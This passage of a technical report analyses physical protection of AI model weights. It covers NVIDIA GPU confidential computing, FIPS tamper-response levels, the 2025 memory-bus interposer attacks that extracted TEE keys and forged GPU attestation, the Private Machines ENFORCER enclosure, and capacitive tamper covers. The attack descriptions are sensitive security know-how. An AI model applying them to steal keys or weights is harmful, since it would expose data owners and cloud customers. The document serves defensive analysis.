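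Blackwell has hardware for encrypting NVLink, although the software came later. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, August 2025) described an encrypted mode for up to eight Blackwell GPUs, but the software NVIDIA released that month supported only one GPU per virtual machine. A user later confirmed in the NVIDIA forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?* that the mode was working on servers with eight B200s. Vera Rubin extends the encryption to all 72 GPUs in a rack.

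All three generations encrypt traffic over PCIe, the standard connection between the processor and expansion cards. On Hopper, the sender encrypts the data with 256-bit AES and places it in a shared area of memory called a bounce buffer, from which the receiver copies and decrypts it. Each message has an authentication tag, and both sides count the messages, so an altered or resent message fails the check and causes an error. Blackwell can also encrypt directly on the link if the processor supports it.

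These checks don't detect a passive probe, which copies the encrypted messages without changing them. The attacker can store the copies in the hope of finding the key. NVIDIA acknowledged this risk for Protected PCIe, which can't replace its encryption keys during operation. Customers who want new keys have to shut down the virtual machine and start it again. *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, by elsiejang1, reports that the H100 leaves certain control messages and synchronization data unencrypted, and that the timing of transfers may also reveal something about the workload.

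The table shows the state of each connection with confidential mode on.

| Connection | Hopper | Blackwell (B200, B300) | Vera Rubin NVL72 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU die to HBM | Plaintext | No encryption documented | No encryption documented |
| GPU to GPU (NVLink) | Plaintext | Encrypted, up to 8 GPUs | Encrypted, 72 GPUs |
| GPU to host processor | Encrypted (PCIe) | Encrypted (PCIe) | Encrypted (NVLink-C2C) |
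| Host processor to its memory | Encrypted by the Intel or AMD processor | Encrypted by the Intel or AMD processor | Not on NVIDIA's list of encrypted links |

### The host processor and the chassis

On Hopper and on Blackwell servers with Intel or AMD processors, NVIDIA relies on the processor to protect the virtual machine that decrypts the weights. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP encrypt the virtual machine's memory, but that memory sits in sockets, which gave the TEE.fail attack of 2025 its physical access. NVIDIA's Vera processor also uses removable memory modules, which NVIDIA promotes as easier to service. A TEE that includes the processor would normally encrypt this memory, although NVIDIA doesn't mention the memory connection among those it protects.

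The chassis of a Vera Rubin rack is designed to be easy to service, which makes it almost the opposite of a security module's sealed envelope. Its trays have no internal cables or hoses, and their cooling pipes have quick-disconnect couplings. Assembling a tray takes about five minutes, compared with more than an hour and a half for Blackwell. The rack can also keep working while a technician replaces an NVLink switch tray, because the remaining switches take over its traffic. These features help operators avoid downtime, but they would also help an intruder.

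The rack has many sensors that might detect an intruder by chance. Its management software detects coolant leaks, monitors link quality and analyses thousands of other readings to predict faults. If someone removed a tray or damaged a connection, an operator would probably see an alert. However, the same alert appears during an ordinary repair, and NVIDIA does not describe any mechanism that erases keys in response to these readings. Many server makers also offer a switch that detects when someone opens the lid, but it usually only logs the event, which makes it a form of tamper evidence.

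### NVIDIA's position on physical attack

Nertney and Mandakolathur put "basic physical attacks" within the scope of confidential computing and "sophisticated physical attacks" outside it. They don't define the boundary, but they give interposers as an example of a basic attack, with the goal that those "on buses such as PCIe and DDR memory cannot leak data or code". That goal covers PCIe and the host's memory but not HBM. Their scope presumably excludes attackers who open the package.

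NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, part of its guidance for running confidential virtual machines, describes narrower protection. It lists "side channels, or physical attack" among the things the system does not protect against, with no exception for basic attacks. People with privileged access to the infrastructure, including data-centre staff, should be unable to see the weights "through normal platform control". This protects against a technician who logs in with an administrator's password, but not against one who uses a probe on the hardware.

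On its product page, NVIDIA offers AI companies a configuration in which they control dedicated machines and the infrastructure provider is outside the trusted boundary. This exclusion is limited, because the provider's employees can still physically reach and open a machine even if the provider has no software access to it.

RAND, a US research organisation, reached a similar conclusion about Hopper. As elsiejang1 reports, RAND's 2024 study of model weight security set out five levels of protection and called for TEEs with defences against physical attack from the fourth level up. RAND noted that GPUs did not yet meet this requirement, citing NVIDIA's documentation for the H100.

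### A GPU package and a GPU server against the FIPS levels

The next table compares a current NVIDIA package, and a typical server built around it, with the physical requirements for Levels 2 to 4. "Met" and "unmet" are judgements based on the hardware's ordinary construction and NVIDIA's descriptions, not on laboratory tests. "Undocumented" means that these sources don't show whether a requirement is met.

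| Requirement | GPU package | GPU server |
|---|---|---|
| Level 2: entry leaves visible marks | Met: cutting it open causes damage | Unmet: covers and trays open for servicing |
| Level 2: opaque covering | Met | Undocumented: depends on the ventilation openings |
| Level 3: strong enclosure or hard coating, tested hot and cold | Undocumented | Unmet: ordinary metal case |
| Level 3: opening a cover erases the SSPs | Met: there is no cover to open | Undocumented |
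| Level 3: no direct probing through openings | Met: there are no openings | Undocumented |
| Level 3: EFP or EFT for temperature and voltage | Undocumented | Undocumented |
| Level 4: detection and response on all sides | Undocumented | Unmet: no envelope around the case |
| Level 4: EFP for temperature and voltage | Undocumented | Undocumented |
| Level 4: mitigation against fault induction | Undocumented | Undocumented |

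The package does fairly well up to Level 3 because it is a solid, sealed object, like an HSM cast in epoxy. The server already fails at Level 2, although an operator could fix that cheaply with tamper-evident seals. The package's construction doesn't help at Level 4, where every requirement is for a sensor or a specific countermeasure.

A vendor seeking validation would also have to erase or protect the identity key stored in fuses. The erasure requirement applies from Level 1 and covers unprotected SSPs, which would include a private key in fuses unless something else protected it. A designer could perhaps make the key unreadable by blowing the remaining fuses. NVIDIA describes how its GPUs erase session keys but not how they could erase the identity key.

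NVIDIA's white papers on confidential computing don't identify a FIPS validation for a GPU or any block inside one, and Nertney and Mandakolathur place certifications outside the scope of their paper. These GPUs therefore can't be assigned a physical security level. A block inside the GPU, such as the circuits that handle keys, might still have been validated, but its rating would probably not extend to the HBM.

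### AMD, Google and Amazon accelerators

Other accelerators have less documented protection than NVIDIA's. elsiejang1 compared accelerators using public documents and found that only NVIDIA's GPUs appeared to have confidential computing on the chip itself. AMD's Instinct GPUs have no secure enclave of their own, but they can join a TEE on an AMD processor over an encrypted PCIe connection. Google's TPUs have a root of trust and secure boot but no documented memory encryption. Amazon's Trainium and Inferentia chips also have no documented memory encryption, although Amazon does offer attestation for the software that handles the weights.

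The comparison doesn't cover tamper sensors, so tamper response on these accelerators is also best described as undocumented. AMD offers tamper response on its Zynq UltraScale+ chips, but those are a different product line.

Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes the safeguards Apple adds when it runs some of its AI features on NVIDIA GPUs in Google's data centres. Apple keeps a permanent ledger of every machine it uses for this. It also requires attestation from at least two roots of trust, made by independent vendors, for components that could leak user data if compromised. An attacker who extracted one vendor's key could not use it alone to pass off a fake machine as genuine. The ledger would help Apple detect a swapped machine, but not a probe attached to a machine already listed.

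## Memory-bus attacks of 2025: what physical access to a server achieved

In 2025 two research teams published three attacks on the connection between a server's processor and its memory modules. In each attack, the researchers placed an interposer between a module and its socket and extracted secrets from a TEE. TEE.fail, the last of the three, also undermined attestation for NVIDIA GPUs, although the researchers never opened a GPU.

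### The three experiments

Researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University developed WireTap and TEE.fail, and researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham developed Battering RAM. The attacks' targets included SGX, an Intel TEE that protects part of a program instead of a whole virtual machine.

| Attack | Memory | Processors | Interposer | What the researchers obtained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
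| WireTap | DDR4 | 3rd-generation Intel Xeon | Passive | Secrets protected by SGX, including attestation keys |
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | 3rd-generation Intel Xeon; AMD servers | Active | Read and write access to SGX memory; a way into AMD's protected virtual machines |
| TEE.fail | DDR5 | 5th-generation Intel Xeon; AMD Zen 5 | Passive | Intel attestation keys; signing keys from a virtual machine on AMD |

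A passive interposer only records traffic. According to Intel (2025), the WireTap team used recordings from one to build a dictionary matching encrypted values to their plaintext. Battering RAM's interposer changed the signals so that two memory addresses led to the same physical location. Processors control access to memory by address, so an attacker allowed to use one address could reach protected data stored under the other.

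Memory-bus attacks used to look expensive. In *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* (2020), Lee, Jung and colleagues recorded which addresses a processor was using, and such a setup was usually estimated to cost about $170,000. For *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues spent less than $1,000, mostly on second-hand equipment, and thought that hobbyists could do the same. KU Leuven put the cost of the Battering RAM module at under 50 euros. These figures exclude the researchers' time and skill, which probably cost more than the equipment.

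The attacker also needs control of the server's software. The TEE.fail team modified the operating system, and AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* describes an attacker with both privileged and physical access. A rogue operator has both, but a maintenance technician might need an accomplice or a stolen password. The attacker may need physical access only briefly. TEE.fail recovered an Intel attestation key by observing a single signing operation, after which the attacker could remove the equipment. KU Leuven stated that Battering RAM leaves no trace.

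### Why the memory encryption leaks

The processors encrypted the protected data before sending it to memory. The encryption was deterministic, so writing the same data to the same address under the same key always produced the same ciphertext. The researchers exploited this without breaking the cipher.

Suppose a program stores the answer to a yes-or-no question at a fixed address. Someone watching the bus sees one ciphertext on Monday, a different one on Tuesday, and Monday's again on Wednesday. If the observer knows that Monday's answer was yes, they can infer that Tuesday's was no and Wednesday's was yes.

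This works badly on data with a great many possible values, which includes most model weights, so a passive probe on the host's memory would probably not let an attacker read them directly. Signing keys are also long and random, but the software that uses them handles a secret number in small pieces, each with only a few possible values. An observer who can recognise the pieces can reconstruct the secret number, and from it the key.

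Chuang and colleagues recovered signing keys despite standard software precautions. They took the keys from OpenSSL, a widely used cryptographic library whose signing code takes the same time to run whatever the key is. The Hacker News (2025) reported that AMD's Ciphertext Hiding was also switched on. That feature stops the hypervisor, the software that manages virtual machines, from reading the machines' encrypted memory, but a probe on the bus bypasses the hypervisor.

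Intel's earlier SGX design for PCs was stronger because it varied the encryption with every write, so repeated data did not produce repeated ciphertext. On servers, Intel switched to deterministic encryption and dropped the protection against altered or replayed data. This raised the memory it could protect from 512 megabytes to 1 terabyte. Sakurai (2026) notes in *TEE Anchor* that the PC version has disappeared, partly because of its performance. Returning to the old design would be a poor fix for servers that load large models, because they need a lot of memory.

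### From a memory socket to a false GPU report

A customer who rents a GPU in confidential mode relies on two signed reports, one from the processor about the virtual machine and one from the GPU about itself. Intel certifies a key for each machine, and that key certifies the keys that sign the processor's reports. TEE.fail extracted this certification key from a server whose attestation status was up to date. The researchers could then sign a report that would pass as genuine for an unprotected virtual machine on any processor.

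The attackers took a genuine report from an NVIDIA GPU in a different computer and presented it as their own, so they did not need to forge one. The random number that a customer sends with each request would not prevent this, because an attacker can forward it to the other GPU and get back a fresh report. Normally the customer trusts the protected virtual machine to collect the report from the GPU doing the work, but here the attackers controlled the virtual machine.

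Chuang and colleagues ran two applications without any TEE protection, and both still passed NVIDIA's attestation. One hosted programming notebooks and the other was a front end for a language model. Both were built with dstack, a toolkit from Phala Network for running software under Intel's TDX.

The researchers did not report stealing model weights. But a key-management service that releases a model's decryption key based on these two reports would be vulnerable to the same forgery. It would send the key to the attacker's unprotected virtual machine, where an operator who already stored the encrypted weights could decrypt them without the difficult step of tapping the HBM.

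Better protection for Intel's certification key would have prevented only some of these attacks. In another test, Chuang and colleagues attacked Secret, a blockchain network with a market value of $57 million whose nodes all share one master key. They extracted a node's private key from its SGX-protected software and used it to obtain the master key, without attacking Intel's attestation software.

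### Replies from Intel, AMD and NVIDIA

Intel and AMD both ruled the attacks out of scope. Intel responded to WireTap and Battering RAM by saying that it had published the limits of its memory encryption in 2021 and did not plan to list the attacks in the public CVE register. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) takes the same position on DDR5 and lists the platforms concerned as 4th- and 5th-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) also announces no mitigations.

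The companies' position is consistent with their earlier documents, but it does not suit how some customers use the products. Chuang and colleagues pointed out that server TEEs rely on the data-centre operator for physical security, while many applications adopt them to avoid trusting that operator. BuilderNet, part of the Ethereum blockchain's infrastructure, uses TDX for this purpose and handles millions of dollars a month. The researchers showed that a malicious operator could extract BuilderNet's secrets and trade ahead of its users without detection.

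AMD sometimes patches attacks that it considers out of scope. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes a different attack that requires physical access, and the company released fixes for it on 2 December 2025 as "defense-in-depth". AMD probably treated this flaw differently because firmware could fix it. Intel has indicated that microcode updates, the usual way to change a processor's behaviour after sale, cannot alter the memory encryption on its current processors.

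Intel recommended an integrity mode on 5th-generation Xeon and some Xeon 6 processors as additional protection against attacks like Battering RAM. An integrity check can catch altered data, but it would not hide repeated ciphertext from a passive probe. TEE.fail suggested software changes to compensate for the deterministic encryption, though The Hacker News described these as likely to be expensive. The Hacker News also reported no evidence that anyone had used the attack outside the laboratory.

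The researchers notified Intel, AMD and NVIDIA between April and August 2025, according to CyberInsider. SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys* mentions advisories from Intel and AMD but none from NVIDIA. NVIDIA's guidance excludes physical attack, though two months before TEE.fail, Nertney and Mandakolathur had set the goal of protecting DDR memory against interposers. NVIDIA's GPU attestation depends on Intel and AMD processors, although NVIDIA could fairly answer that those two companies are responsible for the memory bus.

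### Checking who owns the machine

No hardware fix is available, and Sakurai considered it unrealistic, as of 2026, to wait for a robust one. Users of TEEs have therefore turned to checking who has custody of a server. Attestation reports alone do not establish this, because a machine in somebody's garage can produce a report as valid as one from a machine in a guarded data centre.

Intel's answer is the Platform Ownership Endorsement, a signed statement that a particular machine belongs to a named owner. In July, Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney (2026) proposed a standard format for it in *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)*. The customer's software compares the machine identifier in the endorsement with the one in the attestation evidence. Sakurai's TEE Anchor works in much the same way but also covers AMD and Arm processors, and in tests on Intel servers it added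 about 5 milliseconds to each verification. The Proof of Cloud Alliance keeps a shared register of processors and their locations, and its members may visit a machine before adding it.

These checks would have defeated TEE.fail's forged reports if the attacker had used their own server. A stolen certification key is tied to the machine it came from, and no reputable cloud provider would have endorsed that machine. The checks would not stop a dishonest employee of an endorsed provider, who can attack a machine that is on the list. Sakurai explicitly excludes this case and leaves physical security to the provider.

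Endorsements can also become outdated before they expire. Intel's tool makes them valid for five years by default, and the proposed format has no built-in way to revoke them, so a server sold after one year might keep a valid endorsement for another four. Bronk and colleagues advise issuers to choose shorter periods.

### Whether a seal, a cover switch or an envelope would have stopped TEE.fail

Ownership checks work only if the owner is honest. Suppose a rogue operator repeats TEE.fail on a server that is in their own building and has some physical protection.

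A Level 2 tamper-evident seal would not stop the operator, who could break it, take the key and start forging reports long before a customer's inspector arrived. A seal is more useful when the operator is honest and wants to catch a technician tampering with the hardware.

Even then, the owner has to seal the machine before anyone takes the processor's key. On Intel's user forum, Elod asked whether a physical audit and a lock could ensure this. An inspection could hardly do so, since an interposer may leave no trace once removed. Replacing the keys when the machine is sealed would be more convincing, and Sakurai mentions that organisations can use Intel's SGX Factory Reset to reset such information when they deploy a machine.

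The operator can usually turn off the alert from an ordinary chassis switch, because they control the software that receives it. A Level 3 cover response is stronger because opening the cover must erase the module's unprotected secrets. The operator could still get around it by opening a new server before any customer had sent it secrets, installing the interposer, closing the cover and then inviting the customer to connect. The customer's secrets would arrive after the cover was closed, so the response would not erase them. The processor's own attestation key would still work, since an ordinary chassis switch cannot destroy it.

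A server could close that loophole with a signing key like the IBM 4758's, which was made at the factory and erased if the device detected a break-in. If customers refused to deal with any server that could no longer sign with its key, opening the cover early would make the server useless to the attacker. The sensor would need power from the day of manufacture, and the operator must be unable to disable it or install a replacement key.

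Under those conditions, a cover switch would have stopped the experiment as the researchers performed it. Level 3 does not require sensors in the side walls, so they would remain a weakness. An interposer needs a much larger opening than a needle, so cutting through a wall would be slow and conspicuous. But an operator who owns the building has plenty of time and can practise on other servers of the same model.

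A Level 4 envelope around the processor, the memory modules and the wiring between them would very probably have stopped all three attacks. An attacker could not connect the interposer to the socket from any direction without breaking the tamper mesh, which would make the machine erase its keys. Control of the operating system would not help the attacker if the erasing circuit worked independently of software, as it does on IBM's 4770. The factory-installed key would be just as necessary here, since otherwise the operator could break the envelope before any secrets arrived. The envelope would also have to enclose the memory, because covering only the processor chip would leave the sockets as exposed as before.

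An envelope around the GPU alone would have made no difference. Its sensors would have had nothing to detect, so the keys would have stayed intact and the attacker could have kept using the GPU's genuine reports. The envelope might even have made matters worse by giving customers more confidence in those reports.

Even an envelope around the whole server protects customers only if their software rejects servers without one. TEE.fail needs a key from just one machine that the software accepts. If a key-management service accepts both ordinary and enveloped servers, an attacker can open an ordinary server and use its key to request the same model decryption key that an enveloped server would receive. The service would therefore have to require a signature from a key that exists only inside an intact envelope.

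## Private Machines ENFORCER: a whole computer in a Level 4 enclosure

The ENFORCER R1, made by the Brooklyn company Private Machines, is much closer to a server than IBM's cards are. Its Level 4 enclosure has room for a complete motherboard with memory and drives. According to Grantome, a database of research grants, the US National Science Foundation gave the company $179,995 in 2012 to prototype cloud computers whose data even a provider with physical access could not read.

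The R1 keeps its memory sockets, the parts that TEE.fail exploited, behind a tamper sensor. However, its Level 4 certificate applies only if nobody has switched on the computer inside.

### Two boxes and a membrane

Private Machines (2021) described the hardware in its *FIPS 140-2 Security Policy*. The outer metal box is the cryptographic boundary. It contains a second metal box completely covered by a tamper-sensitive membrane. A secure microcontroller called the Security Anchor stores the module's secrets and monitors the membrane, the temperature and the voltage.

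The Security Anchor constantly sends a random signal across the membrane and checks that the correct signal comes back. A break in the membrane changes the returned signal. If the signal were a steady voltage, an attacker might supply the same voltage from outside and cut the membrane unnoticed. With a random signal, the attacker would have to carry the real signal around the hole, for example by attaching a bypass wire before cutting. How hard that would be depends on the layout of the conductors, which the policy doesn't give.

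The erasure works much like IBM's, with one hardware key that encrypts all the other secrets. Destroying that key takes less than a microsecond if the microcontroller's processor core is off and 300 microseconds if it is on. The Security Anchor also clears its own working memory and restarts the module, which then provides only a status report. The microcontroller chip has its own protective shield that triggers the same response, so an attacker who got past the membrane would face another sensor.

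The backup battery is outside the box, where the owner can replace it without disturbing the membrane. A warning light comes on when the battery falls below 3.0 volts. In an emergency, the owner can erase every key by cutting a loop of wire outside the box. Only the factory can reactivate the module after that. If the module has erased its keys because of tampering, Private Machines won't reinitialize it.

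### The motherboard outside the certificate

NIST issued the R1's certificate on 24 May 2021, after the laboratory Penumbra Security tested it. The R1 reached Level 4 in every area that applied to it. But Private Machines excluded the motherboard, its memory and its drives from the requirements, as FIPS 140-2 allows, and the inner box can be empty. The validated product is therefore an enclosure big enough for a computer, containing a key store with a serial port and about 800 kilobytes of space for customers' keys.

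The computer must stay off throughout the module's validated life. When someone switches it on, the Security Anchor permanently sets a one-byte flag called the Lost Cert Ratchet.

| | Before the computer is first switched on | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| FIPS certificate | Applies | Permanently void |
| Status light | Green | Blue |
| Customers' stored keys and passwords | Kept | Erased within 4 milliseconds |
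| Administrator's token and device's private key | Kept | Kept |
| Key-management services | Available | Available for new keys |
| Tamper response | Active | Active |

The token survives so that the owner keeps control of the module, as does the private key, which proves the identity of the module's manufacturer. The hardware key that encrypts both must also survive.

Switching on the computer doesn't require a password, so anyone who can send commands over the serial connection could void the certificate and wipe the customers' keys. They would not learn the keys.

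Private Machines doesn't explain why it left the motherboard out of the validation. The likely reason is that a validation covers a fixed configuration. The Security Anchor's firmware cannot change after it leaves the factory, which exempts the module from the FIPS requirements for operating systems. Those requirements would probably have applied if the module had included a motherboard running whatever software the customer installs.

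The marketing gives a different impression. CyberSecTools' *Private Machines ENFORCER*, a directory entry, describes a larger product, the SRX1, as a server containing several R1 units. HashiCorp's *Private Machines* page calls the SRX1 the first "Level 4 certified cloud-ready server". It also says that Vault, HashiCorp's program for storing other software's passwords and keys, can run inside a "FIPS Level 4 certified environment".

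For the R1, that last claim conflicts with the security policy. Vault can't run on the Security Anchor, whose firmware is fixed, and starting the motherboard to run Vault there would void the certificate. The certificate would remain valid if Vault ran on an ordinary server and used an R1, with the R1's computer switched off, to hold the key that unlocks Vault's storage. But then Vault and every password it was handling would be outside the enclosure.

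### What the enclosure does for a running computer

Private Machines states that all services, which include tamper response, remain enabled after the flag is set, so the membrane should still work after the module loses its certificate. The laboratory's work on the enclosure also remains useful evidence, because starting a motherboard doesn't change how the membrane reacts to a drill. But the validated computer is always off, so the validation doesn't show how the temperature sensors would behave next to a processor at full load.

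An R1 with its computer running would probably have stopped TEE.fail, because an operator would have to break the membrane to reach the memory sockets, and that would destroy the device's private key. Private Machines certifies that key at the factory, as IBM did with the 4758's key. An operator who opened the box early would therefore be unable to produce a fresh signature for customers who insist on one.

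The R1 can also sign a record called the witness register, together with a random number from the customer. The register resets to zero when the module powers on, and nobody can write to it while the computer is off. It is probably meant to let the computer record which software it has started, much as in ordinary attestation. If so, one signature would be evidence of both the software and the state of the enclosure.

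Data in the motherboard's memory has weaker protection. The policy describes erasing the Security Anchor's secrets but not this memory, which can be as large as 256 gigabytes. Restarting the module presumably cuts the memory's power, but an attacker could then chill it through the hole to preserve its contents. The temperature sensor would not prevent this, because the keys it erases would already be gone. Overwriting the memory would be safer, but at about 40 gigabytes per second, a reasonable figure for a small board of this kind, overwriting all 256 gigabytes would take more than six seconds, compared with 36 milliseconds for a Blackwell GPU's HBM.

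The drives are easier to protect. An R1 can hold up to 40 terabytes of storage. If the owner encrypts the drives and keeps the key in the Security Anchor, the tamper response makes all the data on them unreadable at once.

ENFORCER is also designed to resist attackers who measure its radio emissions or power draw from outside. The grounded inner box acts as a Faraday cage, which blocks most radio emissions. A filter on the computer's power supply smooths out fluctuations that might reveal what the processor is doing. Private Machines says the signal an attacker could observe is 100 to 350 decibels below the true power draw. A reduction of 100 decibels is a factor of ten billion. The 350-decibel figure must come from a calculation, since no instrument could measure a signal that faint.

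As with the software attack on the IBM 4758, the membrane would not detect an intruder who logged in over the network with a stolen password.

### Power, heat and connections

The policy lists 33 compatible motherboards from four Supermicro product families. They are about 17 centimetres square and have low-power Intel or AMD server processors with 2 to 16 cores. Each can have up to four memory modules and five solid-state drives. The list of permitted parts doesn't include a GPU or any other expansion card.

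Private Machines' specifications don't give the R1's power draw or cooling design. The processors on these boards are rated at roughly 10 to 100 watts, so a busy R1 might give off somewhat more than 100 watts, including its memory and drives. That is several times the heat of a typical HSM. Entrust's nShield cards, for example, need 24 watts each, according to its *PCIe HSM Server Compatibility Requirements*.

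*Tamper-Proof Computer Device* (2019), a European Patent Office application that cites an earlier Private Machines patent, shows one way for heat to get out of a similar machine. The membrane is sandwiched between a metal heat sink on the inside and the metal case on the outside. All the processor's heat therefore has to pass from the heat sink to the case through the membrane, which is likely to be mostly plastic.

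A rough calculation shows how this limits the power. If the membrane is 0.2 millimetres thick, conducts heat like an ordinary plastic (0.2 watts per metre per degree) and touches the heat sink over 100 square centimetres, the temperature difference across it would be about 10 °C at 100 watts, which a designer could easily accept. With an accelerator that gives off 1,200 watts, the difference would be 120 °C and the chip would overheat. Spreading the heat over ten times the area would reduce the difference to 12 °C, but the membrane and the metal on both sides would have to be much larger. The alternative is to pipe coolant through the envelope.

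The R1's connections are also modest. All its interfaces are pins on two ribbon cables, which carry power, serial communication, the battery supply and the signals for the lights and buttons. The policy doesn't list a network port because the validated module doesn't use one. A running computer's network connection would presumably have to leave the box by the same route. The fastest ports on these motherboards are 10-gigabit Ethernet, which carries 1.25 gigabytes per second in each direction. A Blackwell GPU exchanges about 900 gigabytes per second in each direction with other GPUs over NVLink, as much as about 720 of those ports.

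A flat cable can probably pass between overlapping layers of membrane without leaving much of a gap. NVLink cables would need far more conductors, each with its own shielding, and would be harder to seal. A designer could avoid running most of these cables through the membrane by putting all the GPUs that work together inside one envelope, but that envelope would have to contain and cool a whole rack.

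Still, the R1 is evidence that a tamper-sensing envelope can grow much beyond the size of a card, which Staat and colleagues had doubted. It encloses a small motherboard and several drives, and it passed Level 4 tests. However, a server with eight GPUs is many times larger than the R1.

### ENFORCER R2

The R1's FIPS 140-2 certificate is now historical. The R1 spent about seven months on the list of modules in process, according to sec-certs, and its successor, the R2, took much longer. The R2 was already on the list in September 2025 and was still awaiting review in February 2026, according to sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP snapshot* from that month. By 10 August it had reached the stage where the laboratory answers the reviewers' comments, according to another *FIPS 140 MIP snapshot* (2026). It received its certificate on 9 November. At the end of that month, NIST still had two versions of IBM's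 4770 under FIPS 140-3 review.

It isn't yet clear whether the R2's validation covers a running computer. CyberSecTools' *Private Machines Inc*, another directory entry, describes the R2 as "engineered to meet" Level 4 and able to run standard operating systems entirely inside its security boundary. Both could be true even if the validation excludes the computer. The R1 also had a motherboard inside its boundary, and FIPS 140-3 still lets vendors exclude components.

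Given how Private Machines validated the R1, it would be unwise to assume that the R2's validation covers its computer. The R2's security policy should make this clear, because it has to identify any excluded parts. A buyer who wants a server that is certified while running should check whether the policy excludes the motherboard and whether it describes anything like the R1's flag.

### Other tamper-responsive computers

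A few other companies, mostly small ones, have sold general-purpose computers that respond to tampering. One was ORWL, a personal computer that Design SHIFT sold through the crowdfunding site Crowd Supply. A mesh printed on brittle resin enclosed the whole system, and pressure switches detected anyone opening the shell. A secure microcontroller held the drive's encryption key and erased the key at any sign of tampering.

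Even at that size, heat was a problem. The developers wanted a fanless computer but gave that up because the security design "seals up the hot components too much", as they wrote in Crowd Supply's *Thermal Solution* (2017). They used a small fan and a heat sink nearly a third the size of the whole unit.

The Zymbit D35 is smaller still. Geerling's *Secure Computing with Zymbit's D35* describes a black box built around a Raspberry Pi module, with a large heat sink on the outside and tamper switches and a battery inside. A conference talk in the video archive of TIB, a German library, promises Level 4 security at a lower price for people who want to protect a server they already own. That may be a sensible goal for a hobbyist, but a home-made sensor has not undergone laboratory attack testing.

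No company appears to sell a tamper-responsive server with a GPU. The closest product is a storage server from Ciphertex, which offers an NVIDIA A2 GPU as an option and advertises "FIPS 140-2 Level 3" security. That claim is about the server's encryption and doesn't imply that the case around the GPU has a tamper sensor. The A2 is also a small card that draws at most 60 watts, a twentieth of what a large accelerator draws.

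## Research alternatives to the fixed mesh: capacitive covers, radio sensing and rotating enclosures

A mesh needs a battery from the day it leaves the factory, and one large enough for an AI server is hard to make, seal and cool. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists how to fit tamper response to the practical needs of AI hardware as an open research question.

Three academic prototypes each address one of the two drawbacks, although none was designed with GPUs in mind. A capacitive cover needs no battery because the device derives its key from the cover. The Anti-Tamper Radio (ATR) replaces the mesh with radio waves that fill the case. An inertial HSM keeps a crude mesh but spins it too fast for an attacker to work on.

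| | Capacitive cover | Anti-Tamper Radio | Inertial HSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest prototype tested | 14 × 14 cm cover | Running server, 45 × 76 × 9 cm | Rotor with room for one or two Raspberry Pi computers |
| Smallest intrusion detected | Hole of 0.25–0.3 mm | 1 mm needle in the server, 0.1 mm needle in an empty box | No intrusion test |
| False alarms | 1 to 4 per million start-ups at 20 °C, simulated | None in ten days, with a threshold chosen afterwards | Not measured |
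| Power needed while the computer is off | None | Battery for the radio and monitor | About 10 watts for the motor |

### A cover that contains the key

Battery backing also complicates shipping. According to Immler, Obermaier and colleagues in *Secure Physical Enclosures from Covers with Tamper-Resistance*, battery-backed modules typically travel by priority shipping in insulated boxes with gel packs, because heat, cold or vibration could set off the sensors.

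One alternative is a capacitive cover, a flexible circuit board about a quarter of a millimetre thick that fits over one side of the protected electronics, with a second cover on the other side. The board contains two layers of copper tracks, each 0.1 mm wide and 0.1 mm apart. Sixteen electrodes in one layer cross sixteen in the other, and each crossing acts as a small capacitor, which stores electric charge. Etching never produces two identical tracks, so each cover has its own pattern of capacitances, which makes it a physical unclonable function (PUF).

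At every start-up, the device measures the pattern of capacitances across its cover and uses it to calculate a key that decrypts its other secrets. The key isn't stored anywhere while the power is off. Drilling through the cover or peeling it off changes the capacitances, so the device can no longer calculate the right key. Once the device is running, the key is in working memory, so the electrodes also serve as an ordinary tamper sensor that triggers erasure.

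Immler and colleagues designed the cover to detect holes of 0.3 mm or more. Thinner probing needles exist, but only their tips are thin, for a few millimetres. The shaft behind the tip is thicker, about 0.5 mm on one commercial model, so a hole narrower than 0.3 mm would rarely let an attacker reach a chip.

### From capacitance to key

*The Wiretap Channel for Capacitive PUF-Based Security Enclosures* (Garb, Xhemrishi and colleagues, 2022) presents a way to calculate the key, developed using measurements from 115 of these covers. The following example takes one made-up reading through the scheme.

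1. **Measurement.** The circuit measures the difference between neighbouring electrodes, which cancels variations that affect both, such as a slightly thick copper layer. The 256 crossings give 128 differences, and the whole measurement takes 50 milliseconds. The software then subtracts the average of each group of electrodes. The resulting values form a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 30 femtofarads, or 2,241 points on the circuit's scale. Suppose that one of them is 1,300 points.
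2. **Quantization.** The software sorts each value into one of eight intervals, which it numbers from 0 to 7 and sizes so that all are equally likely. On this bell curve, interval 5 runs from about 714 to 1,511 points, so the reading becomes a 5, or 101 in binary. The device also stores the reading's distance from the middle of the interval, here 188 points, and subtracts it from later readings. Measurement noise has a standard deviation of 129 points, so it would push this reading into the wrong interval only about once in 500 measurements.
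3. **Enrolment.** At the factory, a random number generator produces a secret, and an error-correcting code spreads it over 128 symbols of three bits each. Suppose that the symbol for this position is 010. The device combines it with the reading by exclusive-or, which gives a 1 wherever two bits differ, and stores the result, 111. A thief who finds 111 in the flash memory can't tell from it what either the reading or the symbol was.
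4. **Recovery.** At the next start-up, the device measures 101 again, combines it with the stored 111 and gets back 010. Once it has all 128 symbols, it decodes them into the secret and uses that as its key.

Now suppose the cover has warmed from 20 to 60 °C. Most values then shift by up to 700 points, and a few by as much as 1,500. A shift of 700 raises the example reading to 2,000, or 1,812 after the correction. That falls in interval 6 (binary 110), and combining it with 111 gives 001, the wrong symbol. The error-correcting code can repair this if enough of the other symbols are right.

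### Temperature drift and small holes

Error correction can also help an attacker. A 0.3 mm hole destroys at least two electrodes and scrambles the values that depend on them, but most of the cover stays intact, and an ordinary error-correcting code treats the scrambled values as more drift. The code has to be strong enough to correct the drift caused by heat, because otherwise the owner loses the keys when the temperature rises. But a code that strong may also correct the damage from drilling and give the attacker the key.

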